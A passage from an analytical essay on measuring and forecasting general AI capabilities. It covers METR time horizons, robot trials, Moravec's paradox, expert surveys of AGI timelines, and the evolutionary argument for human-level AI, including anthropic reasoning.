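Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty by the time a human expert needs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for eight hours.

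GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its performance was therefore uneven even within METR's suite, which consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

By spring 2026 METR's task suite was too easy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), and that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can now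 finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of a working-week time horizon. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's original method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

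The update also includes a few tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast the gap is closing.

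### Why the real assignments go worse

Agents do much worse on OpenAI's real assignments than you would expect from METR's horizons. If we fit a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two October figures, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, it crosses 50% at a little over two hours. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is around 40 hours, almost 20 times as long.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% reliability and finds a larger gap. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools.

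Much of the gap arises because METR timed contractors who were new to each task. They were skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists as a day's work might therefore take an hour for the person whose job it is. On a logarithmic scale, that could explain more than half of a 20-fold gap. Unclear instructions and work that no program can grade could account for the rest.

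Naam calls the charts badly misleading about current capabilities. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's work, so his criticism applies mainly to forecasters who read it that way. His criticism still matters for breadth, because new employees also start out unfamiliar with a project but know it after three months. An agent that starts each assignment from written notes has to make up for the weakness in long-term learning that appeared in the test batteries.

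### From tasks to occupations

An occupation is more than a list of tasks, because the tasks depend on each other. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

Success rates also multiply across the steps of a project. Suppose an agent has to build research infrastructure, launch a training run and monitor it. At OpenAI's rates of 43%, 35% and 79%, and if failures are independent, it would complete all three unaided only 12% of the time. The agent is useful if a supervisor fixes each failure, but the project still needs that supervisor.

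Even if AI did most of a job's tasks perfectly, it would not replace the worker. If agents took over the tasks that fill four-fifths of a researcher's week, the researcher could run up to five times as many projects, but each would still need a person for the remaining fifth of the work. OpenAI's September report makes a similar point, that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

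Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 aggregate indicators, seven of which showed no evidence of an economic transformation as of May. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Employment would hardly change in the first months after a system with human-level cognitive breadth appeared.

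### Robots in unfamiliar places

Definitions that cover only cognitive tasks leave out robots. The OpenAI Charter's standard, most economically valuable work, is harder to meet without robots, because much paid work is cooking, cleaning, building and caring for people.

Robot trials are informative when they measure how often a robot fails in a place it has never been. In 2024 a team at New York University tested OK-Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, in ten homes that were new to it. It managed to pick up a named object and drop it in a named place 58.5% of the time, and 82% when the researchers had tidied up first. Robot Utility Models, from the same university, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places, but only on five short tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag. That figure includes second attempts made after another AI model had spotted a failure, and without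 them the rate was about 74%.

A year later, in April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested two-armed mobile robots on longer chores, cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from their training data. The robots performed better as the number of homes in the training data grew, and with about 100 homes they did nearly as well as robots that had trained in the test home itself. In December the company tried harder household tasks, including turning a sock the right way out and using a key, and its robots succeeded roughly half the time after training for each one. Robots have had another year to improve since then, so they can now do at least this much.

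Workplaces are easier for robots in one respect, because a company can hold everything constant. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, says its machines loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina during 2025. This was real work, but the robots repeated the same movement at the same station for months, so it is evidence of endurance but hardly of breadth.

When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's household robot NEO in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. A video of such a session shows what the robot's body can do but isn't evidence that its software can do anything. Viewers usually can't judge the software from a demonstration unless the company discloses who was in control, how many attempts failed and whether anyone had rearranged the room.

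### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Natural selection improved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, because animals that saw badly or fell over tended to die. He called abstract thought "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and estimated that it was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

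The explanation has two halves. Old abilities are hard to rebuild because selection packed so much into them. Recent ones look easy because selection has barely started on them, which leaves people mediocre at chess and arithmetic and sets a low bar for machines. If this is right, machines should reach human level at recent abilities first and ancient ones last. The record since 1988 fits only in part:

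| Ability | Approximate age in our lineage | A milestone for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Too recent for natural selection | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world champion |
| Recognising objects by sight | Over 500 million years | 2015: fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet |
| Walking on rough ground | Over 350 million years | 2022: a four-legged robot hikes a Swiss mountain trail at a hiker's pace |
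| Fluent language | Probably under a million years | Early 2020s: large language models |
| Research mathematics | Too recent for natural selection | 2026: Claude and a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Skilled use of the hands | Tens of millions of years | 2025: about half of a set of hard household tasks |

Moravec argued that the earlier a skill evolved, the harder it is to reproduce in machines. As he would have expected, machines mastered chess early and have been slow to match human hands. But they learned to name the objects in photographs before they could hold a conversation, and to walk up mountains before they could prove famous theorems. Hands also evolved much later than eyes, yet engineers have found them harder to reproduce.

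A defender of the explanation can reply that naming objects is a small part of vision. ImageNet tests knowledge of more than 100 dog breeds, which has little to do with what eyes evolved for, and most of the errors that leading models make on Humanity's First Exam are still errors of visual perception. This reply is fair, but if "vision" means whatever part of vision machines can't yet do, no result could count against the explanation.

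Driving mixes old and new abilities. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for driving about 140 miles through a desert, and the best car covered just over seven. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, according to a study by its own researchers. The cars rely on a form of vision, prediction and quick reactions, all abilities that evolved long ago. However, they only have to steer, brake and accelerate, and they work in areas that Waymo has chosen and mapped, with staff who can advise a car when it is stuck.

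Robot hands had their best-known success in 2019, when OpenAI trained one to turn a Rubik's Cube. The hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest. The project illustrates Moravec's paradox because the puzzle was easier for the machine than the handling. A standard algorithm worked out which faces to turn, while the hand learned the finger movements through the equivalent of thousands of years of practice in simulation.

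### Other explanations for the paradox

Programmers in 1988 had to write most of a machine's knowledge as rules. People can state the rules of draughts, but they cannot say how they recognise a face, because they do it unconsciously. This would make sight and movement hard to program no matter how long ago they evolved. It also explains, as evolutionary age does not, why object recognition improved abruptly once neural networks could learn from millions of labelled photographs.

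Machines that learn from examples need a supply of them. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, but no similar store of data exists for the forces and finger positions involved in buttoning a shirt. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a 100,000-year data gap, after the time a person would need to read the text that language models train on. Companies are now collecting the data. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, more than twice the number of hours an 18-year-old has been awake.

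That comparison suggests that the amount of data does not fully explain why robots lag behind people. A five-year-old who has been awake for under 30,000 hours can dress a doll, peel a banana and open an unfamiliar box. Either children's experience is richer than the recordings, or children start with something the robots lack. The second possibility is a version of Moravec's explanation, in which evolution supplies a head start in learning rather than the finished skill.

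Touch is one way in which children's experience is richer. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and most robot hands have few or none, which is why the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that robots will become dexterous by watching videos. But robots are also limited by their software. In 2024 a Stanford team showed a robot with simple two-fingered grippers cooking a three-course meal while a person controlled its arms remotely. On its own, the same robot could manage only a handful of tasks that it had practised, even though its hardware was capable of more.

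Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. He argues that nobody has tested the claim across tasks in general, and that researchers pay attention only to some of them:

| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Checking whether two short words match | Folding a shirt |
| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Forecasting the weather on a day three months away |

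Nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as matching short words, and few AI researchers work on problems that seem hopeless for both. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks are the ones that are easy for one and hard for the other. Tasks that are easy for people will then appear to be hard for computers, and the reverse, even if there is no such pattern among tasks as a whole.

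Narayanan's argument undermines the paradox as a general law and as a way of predicting which jobs are safe. The particular examples still hold, since folding a shirt did turn out to be harder to automate than long multiplication. To test whether evolutionary age helps explain such differences, someone would have to list abilities without regard to how machines perform on them, estimate when each one evolved, and see whether the older ones took engineers longer to automate.

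## Surveys and forecasts by experts

Estimates of when AI will match the breadth of human cognition rest mostly on judgment, since test scores and work records describe only existing systems. Several groups have surveyed large numbers of researchers for their estimates. A few forecasters instead calculate dates from biological quantities, such as the computing power of a brain.

### The survey of AI authors

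The research group AI Impacts has run four rounds of a survey, led by Katja Grace, that invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each outcome.

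| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted for the first round responded. About 20,000 people received invitations in 2023 and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round went to 19,874 addresses and had a 10% response rate, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published those answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so even the newest forecasts in the series predate GPT-5.

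A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer think like those who don't. To make that more likely, AI Impacts pays participants and keeps the invitation vague about the topic. In 2023 it also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer, and those of them who did answer expected machines to match people sooner than other respondents did, so a complete sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new models first, are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample, and this gap is harder to correct.

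### Why the two dates are decades apart

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that the contrast "makes no sense" and considers the earlier date more reasonable.

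AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so few individuals can have contradicted themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date for full automation by saying that businesses must also adopt the machines. But in the question, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results.

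The order of the questions is a more likely cause. The 774 people who answered about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They still had that job in mind when they gave a date for all jobs. People asked about "every task" had no such example and may have pictured ordinary office work.

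*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. By that estimate, the harder tasks between 90% and 99% would take as long to automate as the first 90%. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap in its own survey results is so large, though it suspects that the definitions and wording contribute.

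The statistical method may also affect the forecast dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves. If none of a respondent's probabilities exceeds 30%, the year in which that person reaches 50% depends on the shape of the fitted curve. This problem especially affects dates as remote as 2116.

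### Expert panels in 2026

Every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In that round, AGI meant AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

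The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, which rises to 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions.

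LEAP's experts were thus more cautious than the AI researchers in the 2024 survey, although LEAP's question set an easier standard in two respects, by leaving out physical work and allowing a higher cost. The difference must come from who answered, or from details such as the requirement that a company actually sell the system. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, under yet another definition. All these forecasts come from people who follow the subject, yet their medians are more than 20 years apart, which is a good reason not to quote any one of them as the expert view.

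The wording of a question in an earlier LEAP round confused readers. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The answer for "rapid" was 23%, which readers mistook for the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. The institute corrected its description of the result after complaints, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) adds that even the "slow" description came close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable option.

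### Doubts about present methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 experienced researchers, together with a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him.

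The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the panel's reasons. The systems of the time planned badly over long periods, could not learn continuously, had no structured memory of past events, and were weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. The point about planning is now the most outdated, since agents finish software tasks that take a person days. Continual learning is still a weakness.

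The question was about methods and gave no date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed, because companies have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer. This shift came after scaling ran into limits on data and computing power, according to the 2026 panel of Stanford's AI100 study, as reported by Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

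### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

The argument starts from mathematics. In 2024 AI struggled with school competitions, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Laboratories want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them, and a tireless system that combines known ideas could find many. Patel's examples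 include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher friend argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because most of the parts were already available.

Patel also cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic on well-defined tasks had become about twice as fast in a year, mostly thanks to AI. Four METR staff reached that estimate after 11 weeks at the company. However, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check it.

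The forecast of cognitive breadth is weakest in its step from AI research to every other field. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all office work. The forecast therefore depends on automated researchers quickly supplying those abilities.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion held on 27 November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to disappear soon afterwards. They differ mainly over whether AI systems could keep improving AI at great speed with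 a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is thin and gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Erdil's shorter-term predictions are easier to check. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can simply be extended upwards. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes him arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. This shows that models improve, but a model can improve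 greatly overall and still have a serious gap in its abilities. Pinker's point about experiments also counts against Patel's date, because a clinical trial takes years however clever its designer is.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These forecasts come from people with a product to sell. When Sam Altman said that OpenAI was setting its sights on superintelligence, he was giving investors and staff a target, without estimating the probability of reaching it.

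### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors: AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054 (median) | 2024 | Solved in 2026 |
| LEAP experts: 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps (median) | 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
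| Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | 2016 | Did not happen |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Did not happen |

The 2040 forecast, a 60% chance, comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). An early success would not contradict it, but 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and 81% is still only about 10% a year.

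Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many forecasts of AI progress with the outcomes. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders predicted advances somewhat too early, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

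AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to conflict with this, since only one of its five settled forecasts came true. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The subjects of the forecasts also differ. The one that came true predicted a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while those that failed include Hinton's about radiologists, one by Musk, and Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. At least in this small collection, people have underestimated how soon AI would solve problems with clear answers and overestimated how soon it would do whole jobs.

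Patel made the second kind of mistake. In 2023 he suggested to Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, that a system that won olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson replied that winning gold would be one more benchmark. In 2026 Patel conceded in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson had been right.

Few surveys ask experts whether they expect AI's abilities to stay so uneven. A respondent who predicts human-level AI in 2042 may think that machines will reach human level at everything at about the same time, or that they will do 95% of tasks by 2028 and take another 14 years to do the rest. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation, but the panel gives dates only for the whole set. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closer in 2018 by asking what share of paid tasks machines could do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Even those answers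 are only about the amount of work, so they don't show which abilities the respondents thought would come last.

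## The argument that evolution shows human-level AI is feasible

Expert forecasts of human-level AI rest mostly on judgment, but the history of life offers another kind of evidence. The argument that some program must have the brain's abilities doesn't show that anyone could find it. The evolutionary argument addresses this gap. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without planning, which is a reason to think that engineers, who can plan, will produce it too.

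### The comparison with flight

Hans Moravec made this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), 12 years before he described his paradox in *Mind Children*. He compares intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers far surpassed the animals within a few decades of their first success. Moravec argues that intelligent animals should likewise give engineers "great confidence" of matching them "in short order".

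Moravec also thought a lack of computing power was holding AI back. He compared the problem to flight. Flying is extremely difficult with an engine that is too weak for its weight, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. He estimated that computers in 1976 were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He allowed, though, that the shortest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase. McCarthy was right about the ideas. Moravec's baseline was a computer that carried out about a million instructions a second. Consumer graphics chips were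 roughly a million times faster by about 2008, and human-level AI did not follow.

The comparison with flight assumes that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult, a principle Moravec (1978) states in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers how a sceptic might have used the same facts against early aviation. The sceptic could have argued that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so inventors might have to breed flying machines through many generations of crashes. They did not have to, but flight is only one example, and people chose it knowing that inventors had succeeded. Engineers have had less success reproducing other products of evolution, such as a body that heals its own wounds.

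### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are anything that might keep people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. The argument itself doesn't imply a date, but Chalmers thought in 2010 that human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not before 2100, and that its arrival within three decades would be a surprise.

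The argument for the second premise is that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to do the same job much faster. Chalmers notes that one could object that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a non-mechanical process, an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

Chalmers deals with most of these doubts by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, because it covers only the case in which evolution had no special help. The doubts about help and luck now apply to the first premise. Chalmers answers the remaining doubt, about complexity, in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He argues that engineers would only have to run a process similar enough to evolution to produce an intelligent system, not re-enact the history of life.

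### What it adds that evolution was mechanical

Masley (2026) argues in *The unlearned lessons of evolution* that evolution built minds from physical parts alone. If human thought depended on some non-physical ingredient, natural selection could have used it only if it affected survival reliably enough to favour the genes that exploited it. Yet its physical effects would also have to be so slight that no physics experiment has detected them. Masley finds this combination bizarre, and complains that many people who accept evolution still talk as if "real" understanding or creativity were something beyond physical parts interacting.

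If Masley is right, engineers have every ingredient that evolution had. This helps even against Penrose's view that the brain uses physical processes that a Turing machine cannot reproduce. If those processes exist, evolution found them in ordinary matter. Chalmers points out that an artificial system could use them too, since the argument does not require the system to be a conventional computer.

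But a mechanical process can still have a very lucky outcome, such as a winning ticket in a lottery drawn by machine. "Mechanically and nonmiraculously" therefore combines two claims, that evolution was mechanical and that it did not depend on extreme luck. Masley's reasoning supports only the first, because physics alone does not establish how probable the outcome was.

### Two arguments with a shared premise

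Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find two different arguments in this line of thought. Both concern systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains, so breadth is part of the conclusion. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
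3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about one particular method. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each of them, and copies the best with random changes, over and over. This argument shares premises 1 and 2 and then continues:

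- **3\*.** Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat natural selection's search within a human timescale.
- **4\*.** So engineers will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running genetic algorithms.

Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3\* has to be assessed by calculation, and they calculated that straightforwardly repeating evolution would still be infeasible after another century of steady growth in computing power.

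Premise 3 depends on confidence in engineers, which facts about evolution cannot provide. Someone with enough of that confidence does not need the rest of the argument, because they expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution could not. Someone with no confidence in engineers will not be persuaded by the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The argument is useful to people in between, who think engineers can probably do whatever was fairly easy for evolution.

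McCarthy's comments include a reason to be at least that confident. He observed that evolution could not reach every possible design. Evolution has to proceed through animals that survive and breed, whereas an engineer can throw away a working machine and start again. So a problem that is hard for evolution can be easier for people.

Both arguments need premise 2, and Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper on it.

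### Why success on Earth may prove so little

Premise 2 sounds like common sense. If someone tries a thing once and it works, it was probably not absurdly unlikely to work. But this reasoning assumes that the observer would have seen a failure if there had been one. Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios in which that is not so:

| | Non-hard Intelligence | Hard Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Route from the simplest nervous systems | A smooth path of small improvements | No smooth path, and few designs that work |
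| Planets with life that produce human-level intelligence | Most | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | All | All |

The bottom row is the observation selection effect. Where intelligence failed to evolve, nobody is there to record the failure. Using our own existence to estimate how likely intelligence was to evolve is like estimating a lottery's odds by interviewing only winners, whose answers would be the same whether the odds were one in ten or one in a billion. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, had warned biologists that ignoring such effects could lead them to misread the evolutionary record.

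In a set of slides, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not that hard. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however hard it was to evolve.

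This exposes a weakness in Moravec's comparison. Flight is like sonar, since people could have evolved in a world without birds, bats or insects. Flying animals are therefore fair evidence about how hard flight was to evolve, but people are not fair evidence of the same kind about their own evolution.

The selection effect does not undermine the proof of possibility, because one lucky planet is enough to show that a physical system can have the human range. It also does not undermine Chalmers's other main argument for human-level AI, which relies on simulating a brain, because a brain that arose by a fluke is no harder to copy than one that was bound to arise. After considering these objections, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and relied mainly on brain simulation.

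### God's Coin Toss

Whether people can learn anything about evolution from their own existence depends on how observers should reason about the fact that they exist. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with an imaginary case. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How probable is it that the coin fell heads?

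According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of all actual observers of your kind. The coin is fair, so heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. A randomly chosen person is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but has only a 10 in 1,000 chance of being there if it fell tails. A room number in that range is therefore 100 times as probable on heads, and seeing it raises the probability of heads to 100/101, about 99%.

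Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. You multiply the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you see your number, heads has a weight of ½ × 10 and tails has a weight of ½ × 1,000, so tails is 100 times as likely. Seeing a low number then favours heads by a factor of 100, which makes heads and tails equally likely.

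| Probability of heads | Before you see the room number | After you see it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

Everyone agrees on how much learning your room number should change the probabilities you assign, but not on what those probabilities should be beforehand. Either answer has an odd consequence. With the self-sampling assumption (SSA) alone, you end up almost sure that a fair coin fell heads. With the self-indication assumption (SIA), you start out almost sure that it fell tails, having learned only that you exist.

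### Evolution according to SSA

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then in both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios every member lives on, or has ancestors from, a planet where intelligence evolved. Observing that intelligence evolved on our planet is therefore certain in either scenario, so it should not change how likely we think each one is.

This holds only if the universe is big enough, and nobody knows how large it is. Suppose it contained a billion billion planets with life, each with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligence. There would almost certainly be no observers anywhere, so the existence of even one civilisation would count heavily against Hard Intelligence. In an infinite universe, or one with vastly more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets, observers would arise somewhere whether intelligence is hard or easy to evolve, so the objection to premise 2 stands.

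SSA does permit conclusions from facts that observers did not need in order to exist. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, by the same arithmetic as the room numbers. So anyone who relies on SSA has to study the history of life, such as which abilities evolved more than once and when the unlikely steps occurred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this evidence gives premise 2 mixed and perhaps moderate support.

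### Evolution according to SIA

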